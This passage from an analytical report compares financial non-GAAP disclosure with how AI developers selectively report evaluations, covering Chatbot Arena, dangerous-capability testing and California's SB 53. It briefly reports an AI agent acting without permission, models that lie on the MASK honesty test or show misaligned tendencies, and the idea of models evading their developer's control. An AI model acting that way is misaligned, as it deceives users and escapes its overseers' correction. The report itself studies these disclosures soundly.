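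The decline in adjusted figures did not last. Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade Later*, compare about 115,000 company-quarters from 2003 to 2012 with about 114,000 from 2013 to 2023:

| | 2003–2012 | 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Company-quarters with an adjusted figure from managers or analysts | 37% | 55% |
| Share of those in which only managers gave one | 14% | 5% |
| Lower operating earnings over the next year, per dollar excluded | $0.24 | $0.64 |
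| Lower operating cash flow over the next year, per dollar excluded | $0.10 | $0.27 |

The second row is good news, since figures that only managers gave had the most recurrent exclusions. The last two rows suggest that exclusions got worse. One explanation is that companies now openly exclude recurring costs, such as share-based pay, arguing that they involve no cash. SEC guidance from 2010 allowed this if companies reconciled the figure and did not call the cost non-recurring. By 2023, 89% of managers' adjusted figures left out some recurring cost, and the median amount had risen from 6 cents per share in 2013 to 13 cents. But the connection with later cash flow also grew stronger, which purely non-cash costs should not cause.

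SEC pressure seems to have worked for a while. In 2016, SEC staff tightened their guidance and began writing to companies whose figures looked aggressive. The costs that companies excluded then became less recurrent, but within a few years they were almost as recurrent as in 2016. Ashby and colleagues still conclude that adjusted earnings are useful. In the recent decade, the earnings that companies included were between 4.4 and 9.4 times as persistent as the items they excluded.

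### Results just above zero

Companies can also reach a target within GAAP, by choosing among permitted estimates or changing the timing of a sale. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, looked for evidence of this in the earnings of US companies from 1976 to 1994. They divided each company's earnings by its market value and counted how many companies fell into each narrow band. They found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits.

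For example, suppose a smooth curve predicts 140 companies in the band just below zero and 140 in the band just above, but the actual counts are 100 and 180. If 40 companies pushed their results above zero, they are 29% of those that would have reported a small loss. With similar reasoning, Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss managed their earnings to report a profit, and that 8% to 12% of those facing a small fall in earnings turned it into a rise.

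Durtschi and Easton objected in 2005 that the shape of the distribution alone is not evidence of manipulation. Investors pay less for shares in companies that lose money. If one company loses a cent per share and its shares cost $1, its loss is 1% of its market value, while a company that earns a cent on a $5 share has a profit of 0.2%. Dividing by market value therefore moves small losses further from zero than small profits, even if nobody manipulates anything. They did not find the same gap in plain earnings per share, and argued that the way researchers select companies adds to the distortion.

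Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) found that companies with small profits did not have more suspicious accounting estimates than companies with small losses. They would be expected to if they had adjusted those estimates to turn losses into profits. Tax can also make results cluster above zero, because it reduces profits more reliably than it reduces losses.

Burgstahler and Chuk replied in 2015 that scaling and selection do not explain the gap at zero. In the same year, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported that the gap had disappeared after 2002. This is hard to explain on purely statistical grounds, since researchers went on dividing by market value in the same way. The disappearance fits the view that companies had been managing their earnings and that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made this riskier, although companies may also have switched to other methods.

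One such method is to report an adjusted, or non-GAAP, profit figure. IR Impact's *Market results are brought into question, argues new study* (2018) describes a study by Griffin and Lont, who write that the old habit of just reaching analysts' forecasts "has mostly died out". They suggest that the growing use of non-GAAP figures has changed how companies manipulate earnings. A company that can choose which costs to count can beat forecasts by more than one cent.

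The dispute matters for any published result with a well-known threshold, including the four-fifths mark in New York's audits. An excess of results on the favorable side of the threshold is a reason to check the underlying records, but it can't show on its own how many firms moved their results there.

### Choosing last year's figure

A company can also make the current year look better by changing the baseline. Suppose it earned $10 million last year, including a $3 million gain on the sale of a factory, and $8 million this year. Profit fell by 20%, but if the company excludes the gain from last year's figure, leaving $7 million, it can report a 14% rise.

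In *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, Schrand and Walther (2000) studied how companies treated the previous year's gains and losses from property sales when announcing earnings. Managers were more likely to mention a past gain than a past loss. Mentioning a gain lowers the benchmark for the current year, while mentioning a loss would raise it. Investors seemed to judge the new results against whichever figure the manager had supplied.

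As Curtis and colleagues note, a company can use the same gain twice. In the year it sells a factory, it announces a profit of 10 and says little about the sale. A year later, it reminds readers of the sale and compares its new profit with 7, the earlier figure without the gain. Each announcement is accurate, but readers would notice the change only by comparing them. The SEC staff's answer on consistency between periods addresses the same kind of problem with non-GAAP measures.

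### Long sentences and bad news

Li (2008), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, tested whether companies write less clearly when they do badly. He scored tens of thousands of US annual reports with the Fog index, a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

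A report with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, which users of the index call unreadable. The average report in Li's data scored higher. Companies with lower earnings had longer reports with higher scores, and among profitable companies, those with clearer reports went on to have more lasting profits.

Managers burying bad news could produce this pattern, but it has other explanations. Bloomfield, in a published discussion of Li's study, pointed out that bad news may take longer to explain. A profitable company can report that sales rose, while one with losses may have to describe a lawsuit, a failed product and a new loan. Loughran and McDonald (2014) criticised the index itself because it counts "company" and "management" as difficult words, although investors understand them easily. Li's results therefore show that weak companies publish documents that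 are harder to read, but not that they do so on purpose.

### Does a shorter document change decisions?

If long documents make bad news harder to find, a short one with fixed contents should help. In 2009, the SEC allowed mutual funds to give investors a summary prospectus of three or four pages instead of the full document. It set the summary's contents, including the fund's goals, fees, risks and past returns, and required funds to keep the full prospectus available online.

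In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2009) tested the summary in an experiment with Harvard University employees. Each participant chose one portfolio of stock funds and one of bond funds, and their payments depended on how those funds performed. Some received full prospectuses and others summaries. The researchers found no evidence that the summary changed which funds people chose, although people who could use it spent less time deciding.

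Neither document stopped people from making expensive choices. Many of the funds charged an upfront sales fee, which makes little sense to pay if you will hold the fund for only a month, yet participants with a one-month horizon did not avoid these fees. To make up for the higher fees in that time, their portfolios would have had to earn an annualised return before fees at least 24 percentage points above that of the lowest-fee portfolio. More likely, they overlooked the fees or did not understand them.

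Saving time is a benefit if people would have made the same decision anyway. But the result weakens the argument that readers will act on a document because it is short. The experiment did not test selective disclosure, because the SEC had fixed the contents and the funds could not leave out their fees.

### IFRS 18 and measures that management defines

Most countries outside the United States use International Financial Reporting Standards. In April 2024, the board that writes them issued IFRS 18, *Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, which applies to financial years starting on or after January 1, 2027. It covers "management-defined performance measures". These are subtotals of income and expenses that the standards do not specify, but that a company uses in public communications to convey management's view of its overall performance.

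A company with such a measure has to describe it in a single note to its financial statements. There it must explain how it calculates the measure and why it thinks the measure is useful. It must also reconcile the measure to the closest standard figure, give the tax effect of each reconciling item, and state that the measure reflects management's view and may not be comparable with other companies' figures. If the company changes the measure, it has to explain why.

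The US rules already require a reconciliation, but IFRS 18 requires it to appear in the financial statements, where an auditor has to examine it. Curtis and colleagues describe auditors' oversight of American earnings announcements as minimal during the years they studied. Under IFRS 18, an auditor could catch a reconciliation that doesn't add up, or one for a different measure from the one in the press release. IFRS 18 still lets a company leave share-based pay out of its self-defined profit figure, and an auditor would have no ground to object.

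The standard also makes it harder for companies to choose a convenient figure to reconcile to. Companies using the international standards have long reported an "operating profit", but each could decide what it included. IFRS 18 requires this subtotal and defines it, so companies will reconcile their own measures to more comparable figures.

It covers only profit measures, so a company can still define "free cash flow" as it likes without explaining it in the note. It also leaves out measures that executives mention only in speech or on social media, which Regulation G would cover if the company were listed in the United States.

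### What carries over to AI evaluations

An AI developer could reconcile a test result in much the same way. Suppose a developer gives its model 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 940 of them, or 94%. The developer decides that 50 of the 60 failures involved ambiguous requests, discards them and publishes a refusal rate of 940 out of 950, or 98.9%. A reconciliation would start with 94%, list the 50 discarded requests and the reason for discarding them, and end with 98.9%. Readers could then decide which figure to use. Employers could do the same in New York's summaries for applicants they remove before calculating their ratios.

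The SEC staff's other answers would also be easy to adapt. Under a rule against excluding charges while keeping gains, a developer that discarded ambiguous requests the model answered would also have to discard those it refused. Under an equal prominence rule, it couldn't put 98.9% in the headline and 94% in an appendix. Experience with special items suggests that a developer no longer able to drop failures without explanation might classify more of them as software faults, and the reconciliation would still add up.

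The largest difference is that finance has a standard figure. GAAP determines what counts as a cost before the company makes any adjustment, so the company must reconcile its own figure to one it did not define. In the refusal test, the developer also wrote the 1,000 requests. If it had chosen easier ones, the figure it reconciled to would itself be flattering. New York's impact ratio is closer to a standard because the city set the formula, but employers still have some choice over the data.

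Outside auditors also check company accounts every year, and investors eventually see them in full. The companies that obscured their one-off gains influenced their share prices only until they filed the complete report. A summary mandate does not require a fuller report, so readers misled by the summary have nothing to check it against.

Investors have money at stake and can learn from repetition, whereas a job applicant may read one bias audit in a lifetime. McVay, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Toynbee (2024), in *Experience with Non-GAAP Earnings and Investors' Pricing of Exclusions*, found that investors priced exclusions better when managers or analysts had provided adjusted figures more often over the previous eight quarters. Yet even investors, with analysts to help them, failed to subtract gains whose size was in the press release.

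Researchers can also check exclusions more easily in finance than in AI evaluation. Kolev and colleagues could test whether excluded costs were one-off because every company reported its operating results for the following year. An employer that leaves some applicants out of an audit never has to publish what happened to them. A published finding that a model could not help someone build a weapon would be proved wrong if someone later built one with its help, which is the outcome everyone is trying to prevent.

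## Model cards, system cards and leaderboards: what AI developers report by choice

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a document describing its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran on it. Until recently, no law specified what the document had to include.

### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with every machine-learning model, stating what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example was a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) traces much of today's AI documentation to proposals of this kind, which were meant to reveal the value judgments in a system's design and tell users about its limits.

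A smile detector does one thing, so its error rates fit on a page. People use a general-purpose chatbot for thousands of things, and developers of the most capable models now publish system cards that can run to more than 100 pages. A system card describes the model and its safeguards. It typically reports scores on coding and reasoning benchmarks, attempts to make the model misbehave, tests of dangerous knowledge, and the developer's reasons for concluding that it can release the model. The developer chooses most of these tests, and the card's length doesn't show whether the developer ran others that it didn't report.

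### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a way to count some of the tests whose results developers kept private. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of how strong each opponent was. On the usual scale, if models A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the chance that a voter prefers A is

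1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A model 100 points ahead of another should therefore win 64% of their contests, and one 10 points ahead should win 51%.

Developers could enter unreleased models under anonymous names, see the scores privately and then decide what to release. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. The start-up Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. A separate leaderboard for models that process images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

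Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, published a reply disputing several of the paper's claims, but not this count. It denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer may submit as many variants as the system has room for, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI company that employs several of the paper's authors and competes with the companies the paper criticises. Arena also rejected the charge that its policy was unstated, citing rules on unreleased models it had published in March 2024. But it promised to say explicitly that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

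The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer gains. As with any best-of-several result, some of the gain is luck. Suppose all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good. Their scores would still differ because each variant faced different voters. The table estimates the luck in the highest score, assuming evenly matched opponents whose own scores are known exactly:

| Votes per variant | Standard error of each score | Expected luck in the best of 27 |
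|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

A simulation by Singh and colleagues produced larger gains, but they describe it inconsistently. Their list of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected best score. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the size of the gain. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The table's method gives a similar figure, 14 points, for 50 equally good variants.

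The researchers also tried it on the real site. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, two identical copies would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the higher of the two scores, which would gain it about 6 points on average.

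A second pair, two differently trained versions of Aya Vision 32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and this case gives that argument some support, because releasing the version that scored 1,097 would give users a better model as well as giving the developer a better score.

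The study shows that Meta tested many variants and could keep their scores private, but the researchers never saw those scores, so they could not establish how much Meta gained.

### Llama 4 and the new rules

The argument about finding the best model works only if the public gets the model that earned the score. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but it had entered a different version on Chatbot Arena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model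 falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable version came 32nd when the operators tested it.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta had labelled the entry as optimised for conversation and that the site's rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. The score was accurate for the model tested, but it was misleading because readers naturally took it to describe the model they could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving Meta and criticising it at the time, but his account fits what the leaderboard's operators had found.

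Arena has since changed its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score before releasing a model publicly must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. If a developer first tested a model anonymously, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The 2026 policy applies to all developers but does not specify how many votes are needed.

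New votes correct for luck even if nobody knows how many variants the developer tried. If the final score pools equal numbers of old and new votes, half of the luck remains, and it shrinks as more votes arrive. New votes don't correct for tuning a model to voters' tastes, such as a liking for emoticons, because the new voters will share those tastes.

Arena did not adopt the two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't like.

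### How a dangerous-capability result is built

A developer wants a high score on a leaderboard but may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous abilities, because its own safety framework calls for extra safeguards once the model reaches a capability threshold. It can get a low score without falsifying anything.

Suppose a developer gives its model 100 problems that arise when people try to grow viruses in a laboratory. If the model always did its best, it would solve 30 of them unaided and 50 with a search engine and biology software. Safety training makes it refuse 40% of the problems, regardless of how hard they are. If it has five attempts at each problem and never refuses, it solves 75 at least once. The developer could accurately report any of these results:

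| Version of the model | Tools | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version, which often refuses | None | 1 | 18% |
| Released version, which often refuses | Search and software | 1 | 30% |
| Version without refusals | Search and software | 1 | 50% |
| Version without refusals | Search and software | 5 | 75% |

The first two rows describe what an ordinary user would experience. But someone determined to misuse the model may get around its refusals, so a worst-case test should use a version that doesn't refuse, which developers call "helpful-only". Tools and extra attempts are part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Whether five attempts are a fair test depends on the task. A hacker can see which of five break-in attempts worked, but a beginner with five different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

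The developer then needs people to compare the model with. If specialist virologists solve 60% of the problems and biology graduates solve 35%, a model that solves 50% is both "below expert level" and better than most people with a biology degree. The human score also depends on how much time the participants had and whether they could look things up.

A developer can run an uplift trial to measure how much the model would help a person, which none of these figures does. One group attempts a task with the model and another with only ordinary tools. These trials are expensive, and small ones are easy to misread. If 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time. The developer could truthfully write that it found "no statistically significant uplift". To have an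 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 40%, it would need about 80 people in each group.

Few readers could check even this much, because such trials are rare. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run one for its flagship model. It also found, though, that the leading companies record their elicitation methods, including tests of helpful-only versions and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

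### From a score to "below the threshold"

A capability threshold usually describes a real-world effect, such as giving a beginner significant help towards a biological weapon, whereas a test score measures performance on a set of questions. To conclude from a score of 50% that a model is below the threshold, the developer has to assume that the questions cover the hard parts of the task, that its testers got close to the most the model can do, and that nobody will get much better results after release with new tools or prompts.

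A high score shows that a model can solve the test problems, though other obstacles might still stop an attacker. A low score is harder to interpret, because either the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to elicit it. Readers can't tell which if the system card doesn't describe how the testers tried to elicit the ability.

Readers also need to know where the threshold is. For SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. If a framework sets the threshold at "severe" harm, the developer that wrote it also decides whether a model's score of 50% on an evaluation reaches it.

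Several experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute made related criticisms. One criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said companies don't explain how they choose which risks to test. Another found "gaping holes" in the assessment by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which included no data on whether its model could carry out AI research. The institute also reports OpenAI's admission that outsiders finished testing only after some period of broad use inside the company. A conclusion that a model is safe to release, even if correct, doesn't cover the earlier period when staff were already using it.

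Developers have a reasonable defence of flexible thresholds. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the science is this uncertain. Developers might have to abandon a precise threshold, such as 60% on a particular set of questions, once models had learned to answer those questions without becoming more useful to an attacker. This justifies using judgement to interpret a result, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the model version, the number of attempts or the human scores, since a developer can publish those and still use its judgement.

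A company can also change its threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks had weaker commitments than the originals and no record of what had changed or why, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company was making a sensible update or backing away from its commitments.

### What reviews of these documents find

Besides the two reviews above, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored how much AI companies publish about their main models. Kuehnert and colleagues looked at vendors that sell AI systems to American local governments. The four reviews score different things:

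| Review | What it covers | How it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | 100 indicators of what a company discloses | Average of 41 out of 100, ranging from 14 to 95 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 indicators, with letter grades from seven experts | From 0.33 to 2.66, where an A is 4.0 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Median of 18%, ranging from 8% to 34% |
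| Kuehnert and colleagues | 39 vendor documents | Three-point scale on four topics | Lowest mark on training data for 22 of the 39 |

The transparency index gave IBM 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Most companies report tests of their models' abilities and risks, but few give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how far its test questions overlap with its training data. A model that saw the questions in training may be recalling the answers, in which case its score is a poor measure of how well it handles new problems.

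The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek and, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out, revised its criteria for the first time. The new companies can't explain all of it, because six companies' own scores also fell. Wan and colleagues report drops of 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at the French company Mistral. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

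Scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on themselves, and those that did scored considerably higher. The team had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's index goes further and counts a completed survey as an indicator. Another of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a company can reject that proposal and still test its models carefully.

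The institute's grades for risk assessment are a better guide to the quality of testing than its overall scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

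All of these scores measure omission, which is different from selection. A low score means a company didn't publish something, whether because it had a bad result, wanted to protect a secret or never ran the test. A company could also publish selectively and still score high. One of the index's indicators is whether a developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results at release. A developer that ran ten such tests and published the best five might still get the point, because the scorers couldn't know about the other five.

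### What vendors tell local governments

Smaller vendors face the same choices with less public attention. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies that want to sell them AI systems to complete a FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions. Hundreds of vendors use it. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine vendors and ten public officials. Two researchers scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

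Vendors wrote most clearly about what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the highest mark on that topic. On performance, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as word error rate. Others gave a number that readers couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing". None of the reported tests used publicly available data. One vendor answered the performance question by saying that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70% to 90%, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show how many mistakes the reports contained.

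The interviews help explain these gaps. Some vendors treated the form as advertising because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable list. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Others worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests. Many build their products on models from companies such as OpenAI and don't know what data those models were trained on, so they couldn't answer the question about training data.

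These reasons are plausible, and nothing in the study shows that the 21 vendors were hiding bad results. Some may never have measured performance. For a city official choosing a chatbot, it makes little difference whether a vendor is hiding its error rate or doesn't know it. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to treat a FactSheet as a starting point and ask follow-up questions. They also warn policymakers that similar self-reports, whether voluntary or mandatory, may have the same problems.

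The form's design probably contributes too. A vendor can answer an open question about performance with a paragraph containing no figures, whereas New York's hiring law specifies the figures that employers must post. But such a precise requirement covers only what legislators thought to ask for. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that researchers compare the two approaches.

### Developers that publish unfavourable results

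System cards contain bad news, so developers don't publish only what makes them look good. Wan and colleagues note that several companies have said their models needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before release. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks for them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute says capabilities like these have crossed thresholds that companies themselves judged too consequential for unrestricted release.

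Such reports harm the developer less than they appear to. A model that can find flaws in an operating system is also very good at programming, which customers will pay for. A dangerous result can justify a restricted release, and a developer that warned of a danger is in a better position if something later goes wrong. Hiding the result might not work anyway if the model is public, because outsiders can run their own tests.

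Publishing a result that has no commercial upside is a better sign of candour. The institute's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing its model's tendencies towards misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, more openly than its peers. At least one reviewer also thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Even this kind of candour has some reward, because readers may trust the good news from a developer that publishes system cards several times a year more if it has also given them bad news.

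### Reporting standards and tests that nobody reports

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. It would make published results easier to interpret by having developers explain what a test measured, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. It comes with a short template and addresses many of the choices in the virus example above.

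Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) make a broader proposal in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems, interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and built a public tool that gathers published results into a common format. The tool can trace a score to the exact test behind it. For example, a headline score of 99.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on "MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

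The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, which gives a rare picture of how developers and others report evaluations:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting that others would need to repeat the test was missing.
- Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.
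- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers could compare sources for fewer than one in 50.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last figure shows how much scores depend on who runs a test and how. It doesn't measure selective reporting, because two honest testers can get different scores by using different prompts or allowing longer answers. To detect selection, researchers would have to check whether developers' own scores are consistently higher than other testers' scores. There are so few results to compare that they could do this for only a small and probably unusual set of models.

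The tool fills in its cards automatically from existing sources, so the number of cards is not evidence that developers have adopted the format. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because developers have rarely taken up forms they have to complete by hand, but it means a card can contain only what someone has already published. The researchers' wider framework includes commitments made before a test, such as a plan of what the developer will run, though these belong in separate preregistration systems, not in the cards. If a developer runs 20 tests and publishes three, the cards will describe those three and will not show that the other 17 were run.

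Chatbot Arena's operators could solve this problem more easily than a reporting standard could. They run every test on the site, so they know how many variants each developer entered and how each one scored, and they could publish the full list now. When a developer tests a model on its own computers, nobody outside the company has such a list.

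## California: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish summaries of some of the tests they run on their own models. Most of them already did this voluntarily, and the law leaves them many of the choices they had before.

### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports, and summaries of four things. The table compares these with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex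 System Card* (2026), which describes a coding model from February 2026:

| The law requires a summary of | Example from the system card |
|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's safety framework | Tests of biology, hacking and AI research skills |
| The results | The model completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks |
| The extent to which outside evaluators took part | Four outside organisations tested the model |
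| Other steps taken under the framework | Monitoring of users, identity checks, training to refuse harmful requests |

Smaller developers of frontier models publish only the basic facts. The law accepts a system card that contains the required items, so companies that already published detailed cards may have had little to add.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Discrimination by a hiring model against thousands of applicants would not meet this definition.

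Large developers must also publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they define capability thresholds, test for them, use outside evaluators and decide whether to release a model. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found that companies sometimes weakened earlier frameworks without recording what had changed, and this requirement addresses that problem.

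### What the law leaves open

SB 53 does not define a summary or set a minimum length for one. It also doesn't list the tests a developer must run or set the thresholds. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators. The California Legislature states in the law's findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but the law does little to standardise the reporting it requires.

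OpenAI tests models on 15 simulated cyberattacks and counts each as completed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeded once in each scenario would score 100% by this measure, but only about 6% if OpenAI averaged all the attempts. SB 53 doesn't specify which figure to publish. A developer might write that it tested the model's hacking ability and found it below the threshold, without giving any figures. It is unclear whether a court would accept so short a summary of "the results".

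The duty also covers only assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework. If a research team runs an exploratory test that the framework does not call for, the law does not clearly require the developer to mention it.

Developers also decide which of their models a threshold applies to. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, gives an example from before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit, though this single result is weak evidence that xAI aimed for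 that score.

A new report is due only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

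Developers can choose which of their promises become legally binding, and a legal duty to keep promises gives them a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework written for the new law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

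Even voluntary thresholds can put pressure on the people who judge test results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has written that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. His first-hand account is evidence of a motive for selective assessment, but not of selective assessment itself.

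Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, argues that a law may be stronger if it doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. OpenAI, for example, has already replaced some of its own tests because they had become too easy. But a law could still require developers to disclose basic facts about any test, such as the number of attempts.

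### Limits on developers' discretion

SB 53 forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The word "misleading" can cover a summary in which every sentence is true. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons, and the model exceeds the developer's threshold on four. A summary that described only the other six and concluded that the model posed little risk would probably be misleading. It would be harder to show that a summary was misleading if it described the six without drawing a conclusion.

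The ban does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but careless statement does not qualify for this exception. The exception protects a developer whose honest assessment turns out to be wrong, which seems fair when the science is uncertain. It also gives a developer that chose its evidence selectively a defence that outsiders would struggle to rebut without the full record.

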